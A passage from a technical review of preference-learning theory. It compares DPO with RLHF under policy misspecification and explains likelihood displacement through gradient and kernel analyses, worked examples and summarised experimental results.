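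Training changed every layer of these language models, which adds terms to the update that the theory leaves out. The predicted direction mostly held when the wording changed, so those terms don't usually cancel the effect. This is good evidence that a conclusion that assumes fixed features can carry over to transformers, but it doesn't show that the features stayed fixed.

### How the output layer and the features share the work

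The empirical neural tangent kernel separates learning in the output layer from learning in the layers below. For next-token logits $Wh$, with output matrix $W$, hidden states $h$ and $h'$ for two texts, and weights $\theta_h$ in the lower layers, the kernel is

$$K=\underbrace{(h^\top h')\,I}_{\text{output layer}}+\underbrace{W\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial\theta_h}\Big(\frac{\partial h'}{\partial\theta_h}\Big)^{\!\top}W^\top}_{\text{lower layers}}.$$

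A log-linear policy with frozen hidden states would have only the output-layer part. A model in the lazy regime uses both parts, evaluated at the starting weights.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) measures the two parts in RoBERTa-base on CommitmentBank, a small language-inference task. At the start of ordinary fine-tuning, the lower layers accounted for about 20% of the predicted change in outputs. Training the classification layer alone first increased its norm from about 1 to 25. Because $W$ appears twice in the second term, the lower layers then accounted for almost all of the predicted change. Kernel regression reached 79.2% with the output-layer part alone and 86.3% with the full kernel after that first stage. Which part contributes more therefore depends on the scale of the output layer as well as on the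 task.

Tomihari applied the same split to reinforcement learning. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, hidden states from different samples had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. When hidden states point in similar directions, rewarding a token in one context also raises its logit in most others. A policy would therefore learn slowly from the output-layer part alone if it had to favor a token in one context and avoid it in another.

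To test the consequence, Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, using the existing reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. In ordinary training, the output layer went through its total change faster than any other group of weights. Yet training it alone raised reward only a little, and the large gain came when the other layers were unfrozen. Training the output layer first did speed up the later stage, but it did not reduce how far the hidden states moved or enlarge the output layer's norm as it had in classification.

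This counts against a policy with every layer frozen except the last, although the first stage may have been too short to show what the frozen features could eventually do. Similar features slow a linear learner but don't prevent it from using the small differences between them.

Small changes below the output layer can achieve much more. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) froze a base model and added one trainable vector at each of several layers, the same for every input. Trained to imitate a model that had been through RLVR, these vectors recovered more than 85% of that model's gain on most tasks. A vector added at a middle layer passes through the nonlinear layers above it, so its effect still varies with the text. The relevant features for such a policy are the gradients with respect to those vectors. There may be few of these features, but they are not linear functions of the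 last hidden state.

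## When DPO and RLHF should give the same policy

With a tabular policy and enough comparisons, DPO and RLHF must learn the same policy. On language models they usually don't, and in the best-controlled experiment the gap was more than ten percentage points. In theory, restricting the policy class is enough to make the two methods learn different policies, and freezing layers of a small language model produced a difference in the predicted direction. It is less clear that misspecification explains the gap between fully trained models, because the methods also differ in where their training responses come from and in how well they learn the reward.

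### The tabular prediction

With unlimited comparisons, the DPO loss is smallest when, for every pair of responses that people compared, the gap in the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the gap in true reward. A tabular policy can match all these gaps at once. If the comparisons link every response to every other, directly or through a chain, the gaps determine all the probabilities, and the solution is the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$. A policy that is log-linear over whole responses gives the same result if the true reward is linear in the policy's features.

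If no one compares response C with A or B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between A and B, so C can take any share of the probability without changing the loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a theorem that DPO's set of solutions contains RLHF's and can be strictly larger. This difference comes from gaps in the data's coverage and arises even for tabular policies.

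*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that requires the reward model and the policy to express the same set of rewards, but doesn't require unlimited data or a realizable reward. If both methods fit the same comparisons with the same loss over the same functions, they choose the same reward. This is DPO's implicit reward, $\hat r=\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy DPO finds. RLHF then reweights the reference policy by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which gives back $\hat\pi$. The paper proves this for an objective that rewards entropy and has no reference policy. With a reference policy, its theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the unrestricted DPO optimum. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for the case of unlimited data.

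Real reward models don't meet the condition exactly, because explicit and implicit reward models can share a network and still express different functions.

### What DPO does when it cannot fit the reward

A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can't match every true reward gap. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out which policy DPO then chooses. Write $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward and $n_{x,y,y'}$ for the number of times people compared $y$ with $y'$. DPO solves

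$$\min_\theta\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where each term compares two yes-or-no probabilities. This is a projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the policy class can express. If the class contains the true reward, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the most frequent comparisons best, at the expense of the rest.

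Their example has one prompt, three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a log-linear policy with a single weight:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1)}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}.$$

The reference policy is uniform ($\theta=0$). Subtracting 1 from every reward changes no preference, so we can use 1, 2 and 0. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{e^{\theta}+2e^{-\theta}}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1},$$

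which is 1 at $\theta=0$ and below 1 for every positive $\theta$. At $\theta=0.5$ the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the expected reward falls to 0.88. The best response has become the least likely.

DPO will choose a positive $\theta$ if the data contains enough comparisons of the first response with the third. People prefer the first, and raising $\theta$ is the only way this policy can fit that preference. Differentiating the loss at $\theta=0$ gives the exact condition, which doesn't depend on $\beta$:

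$$n_{13}>2\,n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}.$$

Gopalan and colleagues trained the policy with two sets of counts. AuxDPO is their proposed correction.

| Comparisons ($n_{12}$, $n_{23}$, $n_{13}$) | Method | $\theta$ | Probabilities | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.199 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
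| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

RLHF with an accurate reward model can't fail in this way. The reference policy is in the policy class and its KL penalty is zero, so the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty must have at least as high a reward as the reference policy. DPO fails here even though the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so good coverage doesn't prevent the problem.

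### When misspecified methods still agree

The example depends on lopsided counts. When $\beta$ is large, the policy stays near the reference and RLHF has an approximate solution. With $g=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$,

$$\theta_{\text{RLHF}}\approx\theta_0+\frac1\beta F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^*(x,y)\,g\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[gg^\top\big].$$

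This is a least-squares fit of the reward by the gradients, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, so RLHF is a projection too. If reward gaps are small, DPO also reduces to least squares, weighted by how often each pair appears. The two sets of weights match when people compare independent samples from the reference policy, and then DPO and RLHF approximately agree even though the policy class is misspecified.

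In the example, $g$ is 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses, so $F=2/3$, the expectation is $-1/3$ and $\theta_{\text{RLHF}}\approx-0.5/\beta$. With equal counts, DPO gave −0.43, close to the −0.50 from this formula for $\beta=1$. Much of the risk therefore comes from comparisons between responses that the reference policy would rarely write. Such data is common. For example, the summary comparisons that Swamy and colleagues used came from a variety of models.

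The approximation is inaccurate at $\beta=1$, the value that reproduces the DPO results in the table. The exact RLHF solution there is about $\theta=-1.0$, with an expected reward of 1.42, but the approximate formula moves $\theta$ only half as far.

### Are AuxDPO's gains due to misspecification?

AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each training response, so that the sum can fit preferences the policy can't. To first order, the offsets must not change what RLHF would do:

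$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,g\big]=0.$$

In the three-response example, this forces the first two offsets to be equal. Offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, together with $\beta\theta=-0.5$, reproduce the rewards 1, 2 and 0 exactly. AuxDPO therefore gives the same $\theta$, the approximate RLHF solution, regardless of the counts.

Gopalan and colleagues then trained every weight of three language models, using either UltraFeedback or part of the benchmark they tested on. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, which has academic multiple-choice questions with ten options, and RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for evaluating reward models. The table gives the percentage change from the starting model in how often each trained model scored the better response higher.

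| Model | Benchmark | DPO, same benchmark | AuxDPO, same benchmark | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.14 | 63.26 | 8.16 | 14.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.01 | 66.72 | 14.31 | 32.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.58 | 45.83 | 6.25 | 12.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.21 | 86.37 | 14.11 | 43.27 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.12 | 61.78 | 11.34 | 22.22 |
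| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.10 | 65.31 | −8.16 | 18.36 |

AuxDPO beat DPO every time. IPO, another variant of DPO, beat AuxDPO once, by about two points. AuxDPO also beat DPO when Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The starting model got 25.4% right. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO reached 27.1% and AuxDPO reached 39.3%. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO reached 52.0%.

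These gains are large, but they are weak evidence about the cause. If misspecification were responsible, AuxDPO's advantage should grow as the number of trainable weights shrinks. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block of layers, or only small LoRA matrices in that block. This is their best evidence for the theory. They also report larger gains when the training and test data came from different sources. Better regularization could explain that, because the free offsets can absorb comparisons that are mislabeled or hard to fit, so the weights don't have to fit them.

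The AuxDPO experiments also differ from the theory. With 8 billion weights and far fewer training responses, the responses' gradients are probably linearly independent. In that case, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint on the training data, and AuxDPO is the same as DPO. The linearized policy could also fit any rewards on those responses, so the training data alone would show no misspecification. The experiments replaced the constraint with a penalty on each batch and added a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets that helped were therefore probably ones that the exact theory rules out.

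The experiments with language models included no RLHF run, so we can't tell whether AuxDPO moved the models closer to RLHF's solution or improved them in some other way.

### Either method can win

Shi and colleagues ask whether RLHF or DPO performs better when the policy class, the reward class or both are misspecified. They assume perfect optimization and unlimited comparisons between samples from the reference policy, and they measure performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

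| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF at least as good | Either can win; equal if the two classes match |

Their example for the lower left cell also has three responses, with rewards $r$, $r$ and 0. The bad response's feature vector lies halfway between those of the two good ones, so the policy again has probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Comparisons between the first response and the bad one push $\theta$ up, and those between the second and the bad one push it down equally, so DPO stays at the uniform policy whatever $r$ and $\beta$ are. RLHF also stays there while $r\le3\beta$. Above that, RLHF favors one good response, which lowers the probability of the bad one but also that of the other good one. At $r=4\beta$,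 RLHF puts about 97% on one good response and less than 3% on the bad one, while DPO puts 33% on the bad one.

This failure occurs even when the comparisons are sampled from the reference policy. It appears only when the best policy is far from the reference, so a theory that linearizes around the reference would not predict it.

The result reverses when the policy is unrestricted but the reward must be linear in the same features. The fitted reward is then constant, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO finds the optimum.

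Whether online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the current policy's responses, matches RLHF still depends on the policy class. Shi and colleagues give a case where RLHF beats online DPO, even with a sampling rule designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's. But when the reward and policy classes match and are both misspecified, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

For language models, they expect the policy to be weaker than the reward model, because the policy's token scores, unlike a reward, must include the value of everything that could follow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further and states that DPO's error grows in proportion to the amount of misspecification, while RLHF's grows only with its square. But it assumes that the reward class already contains a reward with an error that small, so the RLHF half of the result is largely assumed rather than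 derived.

### A gap without misspecification

The same difference between rewards and token scores could make DPO need more data even if both classes are realizable. Shi and colleagues find no such difference for policies that are log-linear over whole responses, because the reward model and the policy have the same optimal weights. They also construct a task with two-token responses, in which the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The policy's score for that token must also include the value of the second token, which can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error falls roughly as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error falls no faster than $d/n$.

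The paper cites a trained reward model in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough. With $d=4{,}096$ and constants ignored, DPO would need about 1.6 to 3 times as much data as the reward model. However, the proof for the reward model relies on a search over sets of $k$ features, which is generally too slow to run. The paper also analyzes a practical alternative, but its guaranteed error falls only as $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, where the practical method's guarantee is worse than $d/n$. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for reward models trained in practice.

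### Freezing layers to create misspecification

Shi and colleagues tested their table on GPT-2 Large (774 million weights), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and head. They compared RLHF with online DPO and ran each experiment three times.

The results agreed with the table. RLHF did better with the true reward and a weak policy, and online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a fully trained policy. When the reward model and the policy were both weak, RLHF did worse, which is consistent with the table but not predicted by it. Another experiment multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4 in the case where the two methods are equal at their optimum in theory. RLHF gained an advantage as the reward grew, as the analysis of the online DPO objective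 had predicted.

This is the most direct test of misspecification on a language model, because the experimenters changed the capacity themselves. The policy half of the test has few confounds. In the reward-model half, the weak reward model learned from a dataset's safety labels while the true reward came from a separate classifier, so the model's errors could reflect disagreement between the labels and the classifier as well as limited capacity. The experiment also provides little evidence about how misspecified a model is when developers train all its layers.

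A further test compared DPO with explicit reward models, both trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. As the data shrank, the explicit models ranked responses better than DPO did. This matches the predicted direction, but the rates in the theorem remain untested.

### Does equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods can diverge without any limit on the policy class. Let $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)$ for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The RLHF optimum satisfies

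$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{r^*(x,y^+)-r^*(x,y^-)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response, even the optimal policy can favor it, making $\delta_{\pi^*}$ negative. Yang and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is never negative in the dataset.

The tabular calculation contradicts that condition. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=1$. Then $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\approx-2.2$ and $\delta_{\pi^*}\approx-1.2$. People choose the preferred response 73% of the time, and DPO trained on many such choices converges to the same −1.2, so the two methods agree even though the optimal policy favors the rejected response.

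DPO and RLHF give different policies if each pair has just one label, because the assumption of enough data then fails. The DPO loss keeps falling as $\delta_{\pi_\theta}$ grows, so a flexible policy has no finite optimum, while the RLHF optimum for the true reward is finite. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and they attribute the difference to the loss pushing $\delta_{\pi_\theta}$ up without limit. But the loss does this whether or not their condition holds, and a flexible reward model fitted to single labels has the same problem.

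They report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. The average reward term in the formula was 0.20, which means an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size would mean that people choose the better response about 50.5% of the time. The log-probability differences had a standard deviation of nearly 47, so the measurement mostly depends on which of the two responses is more likely under the reference model.

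One experiment tested the effect of a bad reference by training Llama 3 8B Instruct to imitate rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then running DPO on the rest. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. The paper's own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%, so the margin clearly helps a model that starts from a bad reference. The experiment didn't include RLHF from the same starting points, so it can't show whether DPO and RLHF would have given different policies.

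### Comparisons on language models

In direct comparisons, RLHF, which usually uses the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, mostly outperforms DPO by modest margins. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies, GPT-4 preferred PPO's output in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues found that PPO improved on DPO by 2.5%, while better preference data improved performance by 8%.

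The starting model can matter more than the choice of method. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on HH-RLHF from two starting points and compared each result with the original instruction-tuned model. These are win rates with ties excluded:

| Starting model | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, direct reward training | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, direct reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
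| Instruction-tuned | 46.9% | 72.4% | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| After further SFT | 82.0% | 73.8% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

DPO scored lower than RLHF in three of the four cases and higher in the other, where it added only three points to the 79.0% that SFT alone had reached. The comparisons are indirect because they measure each model against the original rather than against the other model.

Shi and colleagues argue that their table explains several earlier results. PPO won in studies with a perfect or strong reward signal, and DPO won in its original paper, where the reward model was relatively weak. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. The table allows either method to win, so we can use it to predict a winner only if we know which class is misspecified, and these studies didn't measure that.

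### Separating sampling from the reward model

Swamy and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. To remove differences between optimizers, they used the DPO loss with the same settings in both arms. In the offline arm, they trained the policy on human comparisons. In the online arm, they fitted a reward model to those same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model, then had the policy write 25 summaries of each post and trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They also tuned offline DPO heavily, and it scored well above previously reported results.

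The theorem predicts no difference between DPO and RLHF if the reward model and policy express the same rewards. With GPT-4o as judge, online training won by 10 to 12 points across a range of dataset sizes. The prediction failed even though the setting was designed to match the theorem's assumptions as closely as possible in practice.

Several simple explanations for the gap also failed. Both arms took the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, which counts against the idea that more of the policy's own samples make optimization easier. An online stage still improved the DPO policy when all the original comparisons came from the SFT model, so the gap doesn't depend on the reward model having seen a wider range of responses.

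An explicit reward model, which scored whole responses, predicted held-out preferences better than one built from token log-probabilities. Adding the reference policy to the latter, as DPO does, lowered its accuracy further. The more accurate models were also better at picking the best of many summaries. The two classes of reward model were therefore not equivalent in practice, even with a shared network and shared data. Making the explicit reward model much smaller or larger than the policy hardly changed its usefulness, so capacity doesn't seem to explain its advantage.

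Swamy and colleagues propose that the gap arises because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward can be learned from limited data, and reinforcement learning then limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches among all policies. If so, the gap comes from finite data and would vanish with enough comparisons, even if that took far more than anyone has. Misspecification would instead leave a gap however much data there is. The steady gap across dataset sizes fits either explanation.

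They tested their proposal by making writing a summary about as hard as judging one. With two-word summaries, online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one point. When they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference summary, online training gave no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the models had not reached their limit.

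The log-linear theory would also predict the two-word result. For a single token, the reward and the policy's score are the same function up to a constant, and they differ more as responses get longer. But very short summaries may leave any method less room to improve, so a stronger test would increase the length in steps and check whether the gap grows.

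## Why the preferred response can become less likely

DPO training often lowers the probability of preferred responses, an effect called likelihood displacement. After a training step on a single preference pair, this can happen in a transformer or in a log-linear policy whose responses share features, but not in a tabular policy. Simple theory is better at explaining how this drop can occur than at predicting which responses gain the lost probability.

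The DPO loss can decrease even when the preferred response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the rejected response's falls by 20, the gap widens by 10 nats and the loss decreases.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites six papers from the first half of 2024 that reported falling probabilities for preferred responses. The two main theoretical accounts came later, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), first posted that July, and in *Unintentional Unalignment* itself, from October. Both explain an effect that was already known, so their best support comes from the new predictions they made.

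### One step on one pair

Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $s=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-u_\theta)$ for the strength of a gradient step. In a tabular policy over whole responses, the step adds $s$ to the preferred response's score and subtracts $s$ from the rejected one's. The preferred response's new probability is

$$\frac{\pi^+e^{s}}{1+\pi^+(e^{s}-1)-\pi^-(1-e^{-s})}.$$

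The denominator is at most $1+\pi^+(e^s-1)$, which is less than $e^s$ whenever $\pi^+<1$. The preferred response therefore becomes more likely whatever the step size. To first order, its log-probability rises by $s(1-\pi^++\pi^-)$. The probabilities of all responses other than the preferred and dispreferred ones are multiplied by the same factor.

In a log-linear policy, the step moves the weights by $s(\phi^+-\phi^-)$, where $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are the features of the two responses. Let $\bar\phi$ be the average features of responses drawn from the current policy. Then

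$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx s\,(\phi^+-\bar\phi)^\top(\phi^+-\phi^-).$$

The log-probability gap between the two responses grows by $s\,\|\phi^+-\phi^-\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response loses probability if the average response lies beyond it in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. With tabular features, the preferred response's log-probability changes by $s(1-\pi^++\pi^-)$, which is never negative, so it can't lose probability.

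Take one prompt and three responses with one-dimensional features: 1 for the preferred response, 0 for the rejected one and 3 for a third that nobody compared with either. At $\theta=0$ all three are equally likely and the average feature is 4/3, so the inner product is $(1-4/3)(1-0)=-1/3$. DPO raises $\theta$, and the preferred response becomes less likely:

| $\theta$ | Preferred | Rejected | Third response |
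|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

The preferred response is always $e^\theta$ times as likely as the rejected one, so its lead keeps growing while the third response takes over.

The same calculation works for any differentiable policy. If $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes the preferred one by

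$$s\,\big(\|g^+\|^2-g^{+\top}g^-\big).$$

The preferred response becomes less likely when the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is large enough. Inner products between such gradients make up the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK).

### Falls that are not a fault

With more comparisons, even a tabular policy can lower the probability of a response that people preferred in some pair. At the RLHF optimum, every response with a reward below $\beta\log Z(x)$ loses probability. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, people prefer the middle response to the worst one, but its probability still falls from 0.30 to 0.16 at $\beta=0.5$ because the best response gains probability.

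Another argument seems to make the fall unavoidable. For responses drawn from the reference policy, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)\le0.$$

This relation holds for fresh samples from the reference policy, which held-out preferred responses may resemble after SFT on similar data, but not for the particular responses in the training set. Earlier work described in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) therefore went too far in concluding from it that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses. A tabular policy trained on one pair per prompt would make every preferred response in its training data more likely, so if those responses become less likely, that is evidence that the tabular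 model is wrong.

### What changes when hidden states can move

Razin and colleagues treat the hidden state for each text as a separate vector that training can change freely, along with the output matrix. This assumption, called the unconstrained features model, keeps the softmax but leaves out the layers that compute the hidden states. The later comparison of implicit and explicit reward models made the opposite assumption, that the hidden states are fixed.

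Suppose each response is one token long. Let $h$ be the hidden state after the prompt, $e^+$ and $e^-$ the output vectors of the two tokens, and $\bar e$ the average output vector under the current policy. Rearranging their theorem, the preferred token's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\underbrace{(1-\pi^++\pi^-)\,\|h\|^2}_{\text{training the output matrix}}+\underbrace{(e^+-\bar e)^\top(e^+-e^-)}_{\text{training the hidden state}}.$$

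The output-matrix term is the tabular formula multiplied by $\|h\|^2$ and is never negative. The hidden-state term is the log-linear formula with output vectors as features, and it can be positive or negative.

Razin and colleagues prove that displacement doesn't occur in linear models, yet it occurs in the three-response example, which is log-linear. The results are consistent because the linear model in their proof has a frozen hidden state and one-token responses, so the features of different tokens are orthogonal. On a single prompt, that model behaves like a tabular policy.

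The theory also predicts which other tokens gain probability. Apart from a term shared by all tokens, the gain of a token $z$ is proportional to $e_z^\top(e^+-e^-)$. Subtracting the output vector of "Never" from that of "No" removes much of what they have in common, possibly including their negative meaning, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

We can't use the formula to work out how large the two terms are in a real transformer. A training step changes a transformer's hidden state through the weights of many layers, which can amplify the change in some directions and shrink it in others, whereas the unconstrained model treats all directions equally.

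### Tests with a single prompt

To test whether displacement requires long responses or many examples, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was one token. They first ran one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

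| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
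| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

Theory for tabular policies, and for policies that train only the output matrix, predicts that the preferred response becomes more likely in every row. These predictions are wrong in direction as well as size. The results also show that displacement doesn't require several conflicting examples, long responses or a model too small to fit the data, all of which earlier papers had suggested as causes. It doesn't require SFT either, because base models without SFT gave similar results.

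A shift in probability from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer, whereas a shift from "Yes" to the same word with a leading space is harmless. Even a realizable log-linear policy could wrongly raise the probability of "Yes" when trained on a single comparison between "No" and "Never", because that comparison contains no information about "Yes". The reversal therefore doesn't prove that the policy class is misspecified.

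Training on other prompts can make displacement worse. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that training on a pair from another prompt usually lowers the probability of the current prompt's preferred token in two cases. In the first, that token is the rejected response in the other pair. In the second, the token is neither response in the other pair, but the model, given the current prompt, already assigns that pair's preferred token a higher probability than its rejected one. Both effects occur through the output matrix and depend on the two prompts having similar hidden states.

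### A similarity score for longer responses

For longer responses, the theorem adds a sum of hidden-state similarities over pairs of token positions, as in the formula for implicit reward models, with coefficients between −2 and 2. The coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, so they set them all to one and dropped the terms with output vectors. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the two responses. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

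$$\text{CHES}=H^{+\top}H^--\|H^+\|^2=-H^{+\top}(H^+-H^-).$$

A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Apart from its sign, the score is the log-linear formula with $H$ as the feature vector and without the average $\bar\phi$. Leaving out the average lets the score be computed in one pass through the data, without other responses, but the score then can't detect displacement caused by a third response. For example, applied to the features 1, 0 and 3, the same expression gives −1. A negative score indicates a safe pair, yet the preferred response becomes less likely.

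These terms come from training the output matrix, so the guarantee for frozen hidden states doesn't extend to longer responses. Training only a model's last layer could also cause displacement if the two responses' gradients overlap enough.

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score by using it to rank all the pairs in a dataset, then taking groups of 512 around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a separate copy of the model with DPO on each group. For all the models they tried on UltraFeedback, the order of the groups by CHES exactly matched the order by displacement. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. Two other measures, the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their final hidden states, didn't predict displacement.

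The theory predicted the ranking of pairs well, but it didn't predict how far the preferred response's likelihood would fall. Response length may explain part of the ranking's success. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so the score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer than the preferred one. Ranking pairs by the difference in length alone would show how much the hidden states add.

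The same paper gives the clearest example of harm. The researchers had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were often trained on two refusals, like "No" and "Never".

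They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, and training on these raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Training on the full dataset with an SFT term added to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland put more emphasis on the part of the update that lowers the rejected response's probability. They write the change in a model's log-probabilities after one step as a product of three parts: its current probabilities, the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. They assume only that one example's relative influence on the others is fairly stable, not that the kernel stays constant. Computing the kernel for a language model took too much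 computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size and found that the bound was relatively stable during SFT and DPO.

Their mathematical result concerns a softmax classifier with fixed features that receives only the push against a rejected label. To first order, the log-probability of any other label $k$ changes by

$$s'\Big(\pi_k+\pi^--\sum_j\pi_j^2\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.049 and 0.001. The changes in log-probability, in units of $s'$, depend greatly on which token is rejected:

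| Token | Probability | Rejecting D | Rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.51 | +0.29 |
| C | 0.049 | −0.61 | +0.18 |
| D | 0.001 | −1.66 | +0.14 |

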